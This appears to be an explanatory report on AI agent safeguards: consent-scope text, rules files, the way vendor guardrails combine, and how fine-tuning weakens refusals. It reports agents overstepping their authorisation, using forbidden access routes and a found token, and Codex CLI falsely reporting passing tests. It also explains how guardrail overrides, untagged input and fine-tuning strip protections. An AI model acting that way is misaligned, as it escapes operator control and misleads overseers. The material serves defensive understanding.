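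Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code harmless jobs in folders that also contained something worth protecting. In a typical case, the agent had to tidy up a directory that held some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a system's passwords. Each job had two versions, identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the agent was authorised to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of cases without the block and in none with it. The percentage and the reported significance level fit a test of about 76 pairs, in 13 of which the agent overstepped only when the block was missing.

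The text came from the task that a user gives the agent, not from a rules file or a vendor's system prompt. The researchers had also switched off the permission checks that would normally review such actions. They built the scenarios to contain a temptation, so the 17.1% isn't an estimate of how often an agent oversteps in ordinary work. The direction of the effect was consistent, however. In their larger benchmark of 500 scenarios, removing the block raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model they compared across products.

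Qu and colleagues regard the block as a flaw in a test because it states limits that the agent would otherwise have to infer from the situation. This gives operators a reason to state limits in the prompt, but also a reason for care, since an agent whose restraint comes from that text will lose it if the text is removed.

The choice of product made an even larger difference in that benchmark. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, running without permission checks, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, an agent that by default stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. The rate for a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products.

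### Written rules against enforced ones

When an operator adds a safety rule to a prompt or an instruction file, the model interprets it together with the other instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested this with a typical rules file. Dhuri published his hypotheses and analysis code before running the tests, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

The 278-word file covered topics such as handling money, storing passwords and keeping keys out of the code. Four agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked through small programming projects with this file, with a neutral file of similar length, or with no file. Dhuri switched off their permission prompts to measure the file's effect on its own.

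The experiment's main question was whether the file reduced security bugs, and it found no evidence that it did. Automated checkers flagged 31 places in the finished code, but all 31 were false alarms. With or without the file, the agents had written no real bugs of the kinds the experiment covered, so there was nothing for the file to prevent. This suggests that a list of standard good practices may add little when the model already follows them, though it doesn't show that such files are useless.

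The file made one agent, Codex CLI, perform much worse on Dhuri's hidden tests. One rule in the file required any operation that might run twice, such as a payment, to take a special key from the caller so that a repeat would have no effect. Another required agents to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more. Dhuri hadn't noticed that the two could clash. Three agents followed the task, and their scores moved by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI followed the rule about keys and added the requirement to parts of the program where nobody had asked for it. Its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, when fewer than half of the hidden tests had passed.

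Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file also required agents to choose the strictest interpretation when in doubt. But the episode shows that different agents can apply the same added safety rule differently. An enforced rule can also be badly written, but it has the same effect whichever model is running.

Dhuri also tested three of the agents in four situations where they might cross a boundary, for example by using an access route marked as off limits after being denied access through the proper one. In three of the situations, a filter that didn't use a model blocked forbidden requests from the agent to the service. Agents tried to cross a boundary in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and in 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the filter stopped every one. These numbers are far too small to tell whether the file made a difference, and the tests of the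 hypotheses about these boundaries were all inconclusive.

A mistake in the test script further weakened the comparison. Dhuri had planned to repeat the runs without the filter, but in those three situations only the group with the neutral file ran without it. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of that group's 45 runs, and nobody knows whether the rules file would have lowered that number. The one hint that it might have comes from OpenCode, which used an access token it had found in the project in all five runs without the rules file. In five runs with the rules file, the token never reached the service, although the filter had to block one attempt.

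Cartagena and Teixeira also found that safety text and software enforcement have different effects. In some of their runs, software blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from what the tools returned. This did not detectably deter the models, which tried to make forbidden calls about as often as they did without it, but fewer replies contained protected data. Under the neutral prompt, the share fell by between 6 percentage points (Claude) and 31 (GLM). The reduction was smallest when the prompt already contained the safety text, because there was less left to block or remove. If an operator uses both, the block remains in place when the text is lost.

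Most written rules have no product setting that would enforce them. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* collected CLAUDE.md files from 481 public projects, used a language model to pick out 870 security rules, and compared them with the controls that Claude Code documents, such as permission rules and sandbox settings. A control counted as a match only if it covered the rule's action, target, conditions and required person's approval without also blocking a lot of harmless work.

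Two security practitioners labelled a sample independently, then settled on the strictest standard, under which 4.4% of the rules had a matching control. One practitioner's looser reading gave 14.3%, and the language model's labels gave 16.6%. The rule "do not run rails credentials" has a match because a permission rule can block that command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because permission rules recognise commands and file paths but can't check whether a file contains a password. They also can't express a condition like "publish only when cutting a release", so they would block or require confirmation for every publication, including the intended ones.

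A project without a match may still be protected. The count leaves out hooks, because an operator has to write code for them, and a team may scan for secrets by other means. The method also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and most of the projects were new and little known. The language model's estimate for a second collection of files was 25.1%, so the exact figure depends on the sample as well as the standard.

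A CLAUDE.md file doesn't show which of its rules have a control that enforces them. The wording of a rule is little help, since by the language model's labels 23% of the rules with "never" had a matching control, compared with 7% of those with "must". An author who writes a "never" rule gets no error message if nothing enforces it, and no notice if a later edit removes it.

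## Content filters: full override, strictest setting, or one category at a time

Unlike a rule in a prompt, a content filter doesn't depend on the model to obey it. But an operator can lose a filter by customizing, and the big cloud vendors combine default and custom settings in different ways. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, an agent's filter settings replace those of the model it runs on. Amazon's Bedrock applies everyone's settings, and the strictest one takes effect. Google's Gemini handles each category of harm separately.

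### How a filter decides what to block

Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm rate each text as safe, low, medium or high and block anything at or above the operator's threshold. Microsoft publishes definitions for every rating. In the violence category, "You are the bomb!" is safe, a fictional fight scene that doesn't glorify violence is low, a graphic description of a death is medium, and terrorist propaganda is high. Microsoft trained and tested the filters in eight languages and warns that accuracy may vary in others.

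A stricter threshold doesn't always protect people better. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default threshold of medium lets that message reach the model. If a school tightened the threshold to low, the filter would block the same message from a student.

Google's Gemini API rates the probability that a text is harmful, not the severity of the harm. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. On Google Cloud, the filter by default uses both probability and severity scores and blocks a text if either reaches the threshold, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. If an operator sets the threshold in the Cloud console, the filter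 uses only probability, so the same threshold can block different texts depending on where the operator sets it.

What a filter catches also depends on where it scans. Microsoft supports four scanning points for agents:

- User input is the prompt that someone sends to the agent.
- A tool call is the action and data that the agent proposes to send to a tool.
- A tool response is what the tool returns to the agent.
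- Output is the final reply to the user.

Scanning tool calls and tool responses matters because much of an agent's work never appears in the conversation. If an agent emails a threat to a customer and then replies "Done", an output filter scans only "Done". Foundry offers these two scans only for agents, and both are in preview.

Microsoft estimates that each scanning point adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. With all four points switched on, an agent that makes ten tool calls would go through 22 scans, adding 1.1 to 2.2 seconds if the delays add up. Operators who need fast replies therefore have a reason to leave out the tool scans.

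### An agent's guardrail replaces its model's

Microsoft calls a named set of filter controls a guardrail. At first, operators could attach one only to a model deployment, which is a copy of a model set up for their own use. In late 2025, Microsoft extended guardrails to agents (Microsoft, 2025). If an agent and its model each have a guardrail, Microsoft says the agent's "fully overrides" the model's, so the model's guardrail has no effect on that agent.

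In Microsoft's example, a model's guardrail has violence detection set to High for user input and output. An agent built on the model has it set to Low at the same two points and has no violence controls for tools.

| Scanning point | Model's guardrail | Agent's guardrail | What applies to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | High | Low | Low |
| Tool call | Not available for models | No control | No scan |
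| Tool response | Not available for models | No control | No scan |
| Output | High | Low | Low |

No default replaces the two missing tool controls. An operator who wants violence scans there has to add them to the agent's guardrail.

### Two meanings of "Low"

It's hard to tell from this example whether the agent ends up with more protection or less, because Microsoft's labels for the settings contradict its definitions. Microsoft defines Low as flagging content "at low severity and above" but labels it "Least restrictive". It defines High as flagging only the most severe content but labels it "Most restrictive". Under these definitions, Low is stricter, because it catches everything High catches, and more. In June 2026, both the guardrails overview and the list of severity definitions still had these labels.

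The confusion has affected customers. *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI* (Kumar, 2025) describes four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who recommended the High setting to let more content through. Kumar tried it, and the filter blocked more. Setting it back to Low let more severe content through.

Microsoft advises operators to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds" and to adjust downward later. Under the documentation's definitions, which set thresholds by severity, an operator who did this would start with the loosest filter available. The likely explanation is that the web portal's labels described the amount of blocking instead. The unofficial guide *Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails* lists portal settings from "High blocking", which stops low, medium and high severity content, to "Lowest blocking",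 which stops only high.

If Low refers to severity in this example, the agent's guardrail is stricter than the model's, and the override added protection at input and output. If Low means little blocking, the override removed protection. Either way, the agent's setting applies and the tools go unscanned. Operators can check which meaning applies to their own settings by sending test messages and reading the annotations Foundry can return, which show each message's severity and whether the filter blocked it.

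### When an operator assigns no guardrail

An agent without its own guardrail inherits the one on its model deployment, even if that guardrail is custom. An agent gets Microsoft's default, Microsoft.DefaultV2, only if the deployment uses it or someone assigns it to the agent.

Removing a guardrail from an agent may not have the same effect as never assigning one. Microsoft tells operators in its configuration instructions that deselecting an agent reassigns "the Microsoft Default", and doesn't mention inheritance. If a company had made the model's guardrail stricter than the default, an agent returned to the default would be less protected than one that inherited the model's guardrail. The accounts of reassignment and inheritance are hard to reconcile, so an operator who removes a guardrail should check which one the agent has afterwards.

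Hosted agents, which are software that operators package and Microsoft runs, follow a different rule. Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes an optional setting, `rai_config`, whose `rai_policy_name` field identifies the guardrail.

| What the operator writes | Guardrail on the hosted agent |
|---|---|
| No rai_config | None |
| rai_config without rai_policy_name | Microsoft.DefaultV2 |
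| rai_config with a guardrail's full identifier | That guardrail |

An operator who omits rai_config gets no guardrail, while one who includes the setting but leaves it unfinished gets the default. If the hosted agent calls a model in Foundry, the guardrail on that model's deployment presumably still filters those calls, but the agent's software could also call a model outside Foundry.

Operators can check that a hosted agent has a guardrail by retrieving the agent's definition and looking for the guardrail's identifier. They can also send a prompt that the guardrail should block. If the guardrail is working, Foundry rejects the prompt before the agent runs and returns an error that names the content filter.

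### How much an override can remove

A Foundry guardrail can't be completely empty, which limits the damage from replacing one. According to Microsoft, the default for text models checks both prompts and replies for the four harm categories, prompts for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's protections), and replies for protected text and protected code. That makes 11 checks, counting each category separately for prompts and replies.

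Without Microsoft's approval, operators can change the thresholds of the eight harm checks but can't delete them. They can switch off the other three checks. At worst, an unapproved operator who replaces the default has eight checks that block only high-severity content and no checks for jailbreaks or the copying of protected material.

Protections that the operator's own organisation has added have no such minimum. Suppose a bank turns on a personal information filter, which is off by default, in its model's guardrail. A team then builds an agent on that model and wants to scan its tool calls for violence. The team creates a new guardrail with Microsoft's default controls, adds the scan and assigns the guardrail to the agent. The agent now scans tool calls but no longer filters personal information. The team didn't choose to remove that filter and may not have known about it.

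A guardrail can also list a control that doesn't run everywhere the guardrail is assigned. Microsoft's groundedness check, which tests whether a reply follows from its source material, works on models but not yet on agents, so if an operator assigns the same guardrail to both, the check runs only on the model.

Developers can also replace a deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming another one in the request's header. If they misspell the name, Foundry returns an error. This is safer than ignoring the header or running the request unfiltered, because the developer learns of the mistake at once.

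### Amazon Bedrock applies every guardrail

Bedrock lets a company enforce one guardrail across its whole organisation, or selected accounts within it, and another within a single account. A developer can also name a guardrail in a request. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), all three guardrails apply at once and the most restrictive control takes precedence. AWS made this enforcement feature generally available in April 2026.

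Microsoft's violence example gives a different result under this rule if we treat the model's guardrail as the organisation's and the agent's guardrail as the one in the request. The table shows what the filter blocks at user input and output under each interpretation of "Low".

| Reading of the agent's "Low" | Agent's guardrail replaces the model's | Strictest wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter than the model's "High" | Low severity and above | Low severity and above |
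| Looser than the model's "High" | Only high severity | Low severity and above |

Under "strictest wins", the result is the same regardless of which guardrail has which label. The rule doesn't change the tool scans, because neither guardrail has a violence control there.

The bank's filter for personal information would survive under Bedrock's rule, since a team's guardrail adds to the bank's. However, AWS doesn't supply these guardrails, so an administrator has to create and enforce one. The rule therefore preserves the customer's own protections rather than a vendor's default.

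The drawback is that a team can't loosen a filter even when it has good reason to. The Imperial College team's hospital notes set off Microsoft's violence filter. If the team had been using Bedrock and its organisation enforced a strict guardrail, it could not have solved the problem by changing its own settings. Someone in charge of the organisation's policies would have had to attach a different guardrail to the team's account or exempt the model.

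### Text, models and regions that a guardrail misses

A strict threshold has no effect on text that the guardrail doesn't scan. In Bedrock, the calling application can tag the parts of the input that guardrails should check. This saves processing when an application mixes text it has already checked with new text from users. However, a developer can also bypass the organisation's guardrail by leaving the risky part untagged.

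Administrators can close this gap with two settings in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, one for system prompts and one for conversation messages. Both default to "comprehensive", which makes the guardrail scan everything regardless of tags, while "selective" limits scanning to tagged text. If a request has no tags, selective scanning still covers every message but skips the entire system prompt.

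AWS's sample policy uses "selective" for system prompts, so an administrator who copies it exempts every untagged system prompt from the organisation's guardrail. Similarly, in the January 2026 preview documentation, AWS advised setting the tags to "ignore" to prevent accounts from bypassing the guardrail, but the sample code directly below set them to "honor".

Developers who switch on Microsoft's filter for indirect attacks, which are hostile instructions hidden in a document or web page, must also add tags marking where the document begins and ends within the prompt. The filter needs those tags to find the document.

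In Bedrock, an administrator must also create and enforce a guardrail separately in each AWS region. If the administrator misses a region, teams that call a model there have only the guardrails they set themselves. The organisation's policy names a numbered version of the guardrail that nobody can alter. This prevents tampering, but if the administrator later improves the guardrail, accounts keep the old version until somebody changes the number in the policy.

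AWS Organizations' inheritance commands determine which guardrail applies. The sample policy sets it with `@@assign`, so a policy lower in the organisation's tree could replace the company-wide guardrail with a weaker one unless the parent policy forbids it. Only central administrators can write these policies, so such a replacement is more likely to be a mistake than a team's deliberate workaround.

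### What strict enforcement costs

AWS warns that if a Bedrock policy contains a wrong identifier, every Bedrock call in the accounts it covers will fail. In its launch announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, AWS says the safeguards won't run and nobody will be able to use the models. The error therefore doesn't leave anyone with an unfiltered model, but one typo could stop a hospital's discharge summary tool and every other application that uses Bedrock in those accounts.

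AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first and watching for alerts about invalid policies. Valid guardrails can also cause failures, because embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, don't support guardrails. Calls to these models produce an error unless the administrator exempts them.

Applying several guardrails can also block more harmless content. Suppose the organisation's, the account's and the request's guardrails check for different things, and each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. Together they block between 1% of harmless requests, if their mistakes always coincide, and 3%, if their mistakes never overlap. If their errors are independent, they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. Guardrails that run the same classifier at different thresholds add less, because the stricter one already blocks everything the looser one does.

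AWS charges for each enforced guardrail according to the safeguards in it, so if the organisation and a team both scan for violence, the company pays for both scans, even though only the stricter setting applies. The usage also counts towards the limits of the account that makes the call, so a guardrail imposed by the organisation could use up a team's allowance.

Even the strictest combination lets some harmful content through. AWS reports in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images.

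### Google Gemini sets one category at a time

When an operator changes one of Gemini's adjustable filters, the others keep their default settings. In Gemini 2.5 and later models, those filters are off by default, so keeping the defaults preserves little protection.

The Gemini API has five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks. All five filters are off by default, so any change adds protection. If a developer sets only hate speech, replacing the defaults would give the same result as merging by key, because the other four filters stay off either way.

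In this design, developers mostly risk losing protections they set themselves. They send the settings with each request, and any category they leave out goes back to Off. If a developer sets four filters for an app's chat feature but forgets them for its summary feature, the summaries run without adjustable filters. In Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, the settings last as long as the model object in the app's code, so omitting them once can affect many requests.

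An operator could also wrongly believe that a filter is on. Google lists Off as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models in its Google Cloud documentation, but its instructions for direct web requests still list the default as blocking at medium and above. A developer who reads only those instructions might leave every category unset and expect that level of blocking.

Google doesn't change the adjustable filter for a model version after releasing it, so an application that stays on one version gets consistent filtering but misses any improvements until the operator switches models. The default threshold can also differ between models, so operators who depend on a certain level of filtering should set the threshold for every category explicitly.

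Turning off the adjustable filters leaves the model's trained refusals and Google's fixed protections in place. Google lists harms these protections cover, including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Separate fixed filters block replies that might expose sensitive personal data, such as national ID numbers. Ordinary harassment isn't on the list, so unless the developer turns on the harassment filter, protection against it comes mainly from the model's training.

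### Permission to switch a filter off

Microsoft requires approval to switch a harm filter off or to have it label content without blocking it. In documentation from December 2025, Microsoft limited applications to "managed customers" and said that operators could not become one at that time. The high threshold was therefore the loosest setting available to most operators.

Anyone can switch off the jailbreak and protected-material filters without approval. Microsoft discourages this in some cases through its contracts, since customers may have to keep certain filters on to stay covered by its Customer Copyright Commitment. The instructions for hosted agents don't mention approval either, although leaving out rai_config removes the agent's guardrail altogether.

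Google's OFF and BLOCK_NONE settings both stop the adjustable filter from blocking anything. BLOCK_NONE still returns the ratings, so developers can apply their own rules to them, but OFF doesn't. On Google Cloud, OFF is the default, while the less drastic BLOCK_NONE isn't available to all users of released models. A developer without access to BLOCK_NONE could set a category to block only high-probability content, which keeps the ratings and some of the blocking.

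### Seeing which filters are in force

Approval rules limit what operators can choose, but an organisation also needs to know what its teams have chosen. In Foundry, administrators can write a policy that sets minimum guardrail controls, which Microsoft describes as the settings a model deployment needs to count as compliant. They can also make exceptions for individual deployments. The compliance view lists violations, compares guardrails across projects and shows which filters are disabled. Each violation has a "Fix now" button that opens the deployment's settings.

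The view shows problems only after they occur. A new policy can take up to 30 minutes to appear, and results arrive only after a scan, which can take more or less time depending on how much there is to check. In the meantime, a deployment with a weak filter can presumably keep answering requests, whereas Bedrock applies the organisation's guardrail to each call.

In spring 2026, these policies covered model deployments. Because an agent's guardrail overrides its model's, agents built on a compliant deployment could still be noncompliant. In the bank example, the model would pass a check for the personal information filter even though the agent ran without it.

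Microsoft has since extended the view to agents. *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (Microsoft, 2026), from November, describes a new version that lets a developer look up an agent and see which policy it violates and why. The policies can require filters for harmful content, jailbreaks and indirect attacks, as well as custom controls. Guardrails with custom rules were still in private preview that month, according to *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026).

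In Bedrock, a team can see the organisation's enforced guardrail in its own account, and the reply to each call includes information about the guardrails that assessed it. The effective policy AWS displays for an account lists the guardrail and its version but not its thresholds, so administrators have to open the guardrail to see how strict it is.

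## Fine-tuning as an unintended replacement of trained safeguards

Fine-tuning can alter the refusals that a vendor trained into a model, because they are part of the model itself. A content filter that runs as a separate classifier stays in place when an operator fine-tunes the model.

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests, even when the operator only means to extend the vendor's defaults. The operator adds examples of the work the model should do and deletes nothing, but training on those examples adjusts the same weights that the safeguards depend on.

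### What the training rewards

Let θ stand for the weights of the vendor's model and Δθ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. Each training example has a system prompt s, a user's message u and the answer a that the operator wants. In the form given by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, training looks for the Δθ that minimises

L_task(Δθ) = − Σ log p(a | s, u; θ + Δθ),

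where p is the probability that the tuned model gives to the wanted answer. The sum has one term for each of the operator's examples and none for anything else. If no example contains a harmful request, a change that makes the model comply with harmful requests costs nothing under this formula.

The earlier proof that adding blocking rules never permits a previously blocked action does not apply to fine-tuning. It relied on each old rule staying in the list unchanged, and a model's weights contain no separate rules.

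*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even training on an unrelated subject, such as arithmetic, eventually weakens refusals. The first updates barely affect the directions in the weights on which safety depends, but further training drifts towards them. In the paper's mathematical model, the early loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this minimum loss by 16.

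*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two ways to change the objective. One adds safety examples, which pair harmful requests with safe replies, and the other keeps the weights close to the original. Written as penalties, the two together give

L(Δθ) = L_task(Δθ) + λ L_safe(Δθ) + μ‖Δθ‖².

L_safe is the same kind of sum as L_task, taken over the safety examples, and ‖Δθ‖² measures how far the weights have moved. The operator chooses λ and μ, and setting both to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning. A larger λ helps preserve refusals of the kinds of request that the safety examples cover. A larger μ helps preserve all the model's old behaviour but makes the new task harder to learn. Both terms discourage a loss of safety without preventing it, so training can still reduce safety if doing so improves performance on the task enough.

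### Safety loss from harmless data

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and counted the replies that GPT-4 gave the highest harmfulness rating.

| Model | Data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
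| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The loss was uneven. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every dataset. Training settings mattered too, and larger steps generally did more damage. (People can also fine-tune a model deliberately to remove its safeguards.)

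Fine-tuning on Alpaca, however, does not represent a real project well. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Alpaca run with Llama 2 and found that the model became no better at following instructions, so an operator would have had little reason to deploy it.

### The first words of a reply

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed that safeguards are easy to lose because they depend largely on the first few tokens of a reply. A model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. When Llama-2-7B-Chat received harmful requests, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". After such an opening, a refusal is the natural continuation, even for a model without safety training. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6%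 of requests, but only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening of a model's response. When Qi and colleagues compared models before and after safety training, they found by far the largest differences in the first few tokens. The answers in an ordinary fine-tuning set rarely open with a refusal, so training on them probably changes the same few tokens.

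To test this, they designed a training objective that protects the opening. For the token at position t, let

Δ_t = log p_original − log p_tuned

w_t = 2σ(β_t Δ_t),

where p_original and p_tuned are the probabilities that the two models give to that token, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The objective multiplies each token's effect on the weights by w_t. At the start the two models are identical, so w_t is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the tuned model makes a token more likely than it was, w_t shrinks and the training pushes less.

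The constant β_t determines how soon that happens. Qi and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If training has made a token about 2.7 times as likely as before, w_t is 0.24 at positions two to five and 0.95 later in the reply, so the model can still learn the body of an answer almost freely.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which gave harmful replies to 1.5% of requests before fine-tuning. Each task score uses a different measure.

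| Training data | Harmful replies, ordinary training | Harmful replies, protected opening | Task score, ordinary | Task score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries (SQL Create Context) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The same three datasets barely affected Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose rate of harmful replies rose from 1.8% to between 2.0% and 2.9% with ordinary training. Data that weakens one model's safeguards may therefore have little effect on another's.

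Recent work on the internal states of fine-tuned models supports the emphasis on the opening of the reply. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built simple classifiers that used the original models' internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the classifiers worked as well as before in every version. At the last token before the reply, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk, typically to 38% of its original size in the versions that now refused less.

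Some studies treat the loss of safeguards as forgetting. One of them, *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), therefore borrows remedies from research on teaching models new tasks without erasing old ones. But findings by Cao and colleagues suggest that the models retain information about which requests are harmful, and that this information has less influence on how the reply starts.

Vendors could extend safeguards further into the reply before they release a model. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on examples in which a reply starts with unsafe text and then turns into a refusal, and the model lost less safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar depth by reordering the training material. It suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

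### Which data and models lose the most

The experiment by Cao and colleagues is also among the broadest tests of harmless fine-tuning. They trained seven open chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which vary the random parts of training. The table shows the number of runs in which compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

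| Training data | Runs with weakened refusals |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0 of 21 |

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca raised its compliance from 0.7% to between 34% and 59%, while training it on MedQA raised compliance only to between 1.0% and 1.4%. All three GSM8K failures came from OLMo-2-13B. In runs that ended with weakened refusals, compliance had typically risen by 9 points after only 200 examples, and it eventually rose by 22.

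The form of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than its subject. Varied instructions show the model complying with many kinds of requests, whereas exam questions show it doing one narrow task. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) attributes safety loss from harmless data to the structure of the answers, how the data presents the model's identity, and role-play.

The loss of safety also depends on how much the training answers differ from the model's own. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, kept the questions in Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones written by a small Llama model. Fine-tuning that model on its own answers reduced its safety far less than fine-tuning it on the original ones. Operators can't always use this remedy, though, because they usually fine-tune a model to teach it answers it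 wouldn't give by itself.

Studies also disagree about the same model and data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on MedQA substantially weakened the refusals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a combination that Cao and colleagues found almost harmless. The two studies used different tests, and differences in training settings may explain the rest of the disagreement. Operators therefore cannot assume that medical exam questions are safe to train on.

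### Medical, financial and legal models

Many operators download a model that someone else has specialised. The table compares medical models with general models of the same family and size. The first three rows come from *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* and give the share of 1,100 high-risk medical questions that received an unsafe answer. The last two come from *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical ethics in which a higher score means a safer model.

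| General model | Medical model | General model's result | Medical model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical | 1.6% unsafe | 61.2% unsafe |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical-Finetuned | 1.6% unsafe | 4.8% unsafe |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Aloe-Beta-7B | 20.7% unsafe | 22.6% unsafe |
| Qwen3-8B | II-Medical-8B | Score of 5.60 | Score of 4.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | II-Medical-32B-Preview | Score of 6.40 | Score of 4.85 |

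All five medical models did worse, but by very different amounts. The two based on Llama 3.1 show that a medical purpose alone doesn't predict the size of the loss. An operator choosing between them would learn more from a safety test than from either model's description.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts on 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. It found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning, even though medical training could teach a model what endangers patients.

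*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested public versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 fine-tuned for finance or law. A financial version of Gemma 2 complied with 71.8% of harmful financial requests. The Llama 2 versions complied with 17.0% of harmful legal requests and 8.5% of harmful financial ones. The paper mainly compares the fine-tuned models with repaired versions, so these rates don't show how much of this compliance the fine-tuning caused.

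A general safety test can miss a model's compliance with harmful requests in its own field. The medical, legal and financial versions of Llama 2 complied with none of 100 general harmful requests, but the medical version complied with 28.8% of harmful medical requests. An operator who ran only the general test would have concluded that the safeguards were intact.

### The prompt used in training and the prompt used afterwards

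The system prompt can change how much safety survives fine-tuning, even though it isn't part of the weights. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on school maths, with or without a safety prompt telling it to be helpful but safe. They tested each version with and without that prompt on 400 harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the model complied with 2.75% of these requests without the prompt and none with it.

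| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in deployment | Harmful requests fulfilled | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt in both training and deployment, as a careful operator naturally would, gave the worst result. Leaving it out of training and adding it in deployment gave the best result, though it lowered maths scores by about 3.5 percentage points. The pattern was the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fulfilled 27.0% of the harmful requests when the prompt was used in both places and 4.5% when it was used only in deployment.

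Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why this works. A plausible reason is that training with the safety prompt teaches the model to answer every question that follows it, so the prompt no longer makes the model cautious. If the prompt is left out of training, its original effect is more likely to survive.

The effect was smaller for medical conversations. After training on ChatDoctor, a set of exchanges between patients and doctors, Llama 2 fulfilled 3.75% of harmful requests with the safety prompt in both places, up from 1.05%. Without the prompt in either place, the rate fell from 4.50% to 3.05%.

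These models date from 2023, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Cao and colleagues later found that the loss appears just before the reply begins, which is compatible with it, but they did not vary the safety prompt.

The operator's choice of system prompt matters more after fine-tuning, because the model depends more on safety text that anyone with access to the prompt can delete. Suppose a team fine-tunes a model without a safety prompt and deploys it with one, as Lyu and colleagues recommend. A colleague later replaces that prompt with a short description of a friendly maths tutor. In the experiment, the corresponding change is from 1.1% to 11.0% for the fine-tuned model, compared with zero to 2.75% for the original.

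### What vendors and operators can do about it

When a vendor sells fine-tuning as a service, it keeps the weights and runs the training itself, so it can build in protections. A vendor that releases its weights can't do this, so the operator has to add them.

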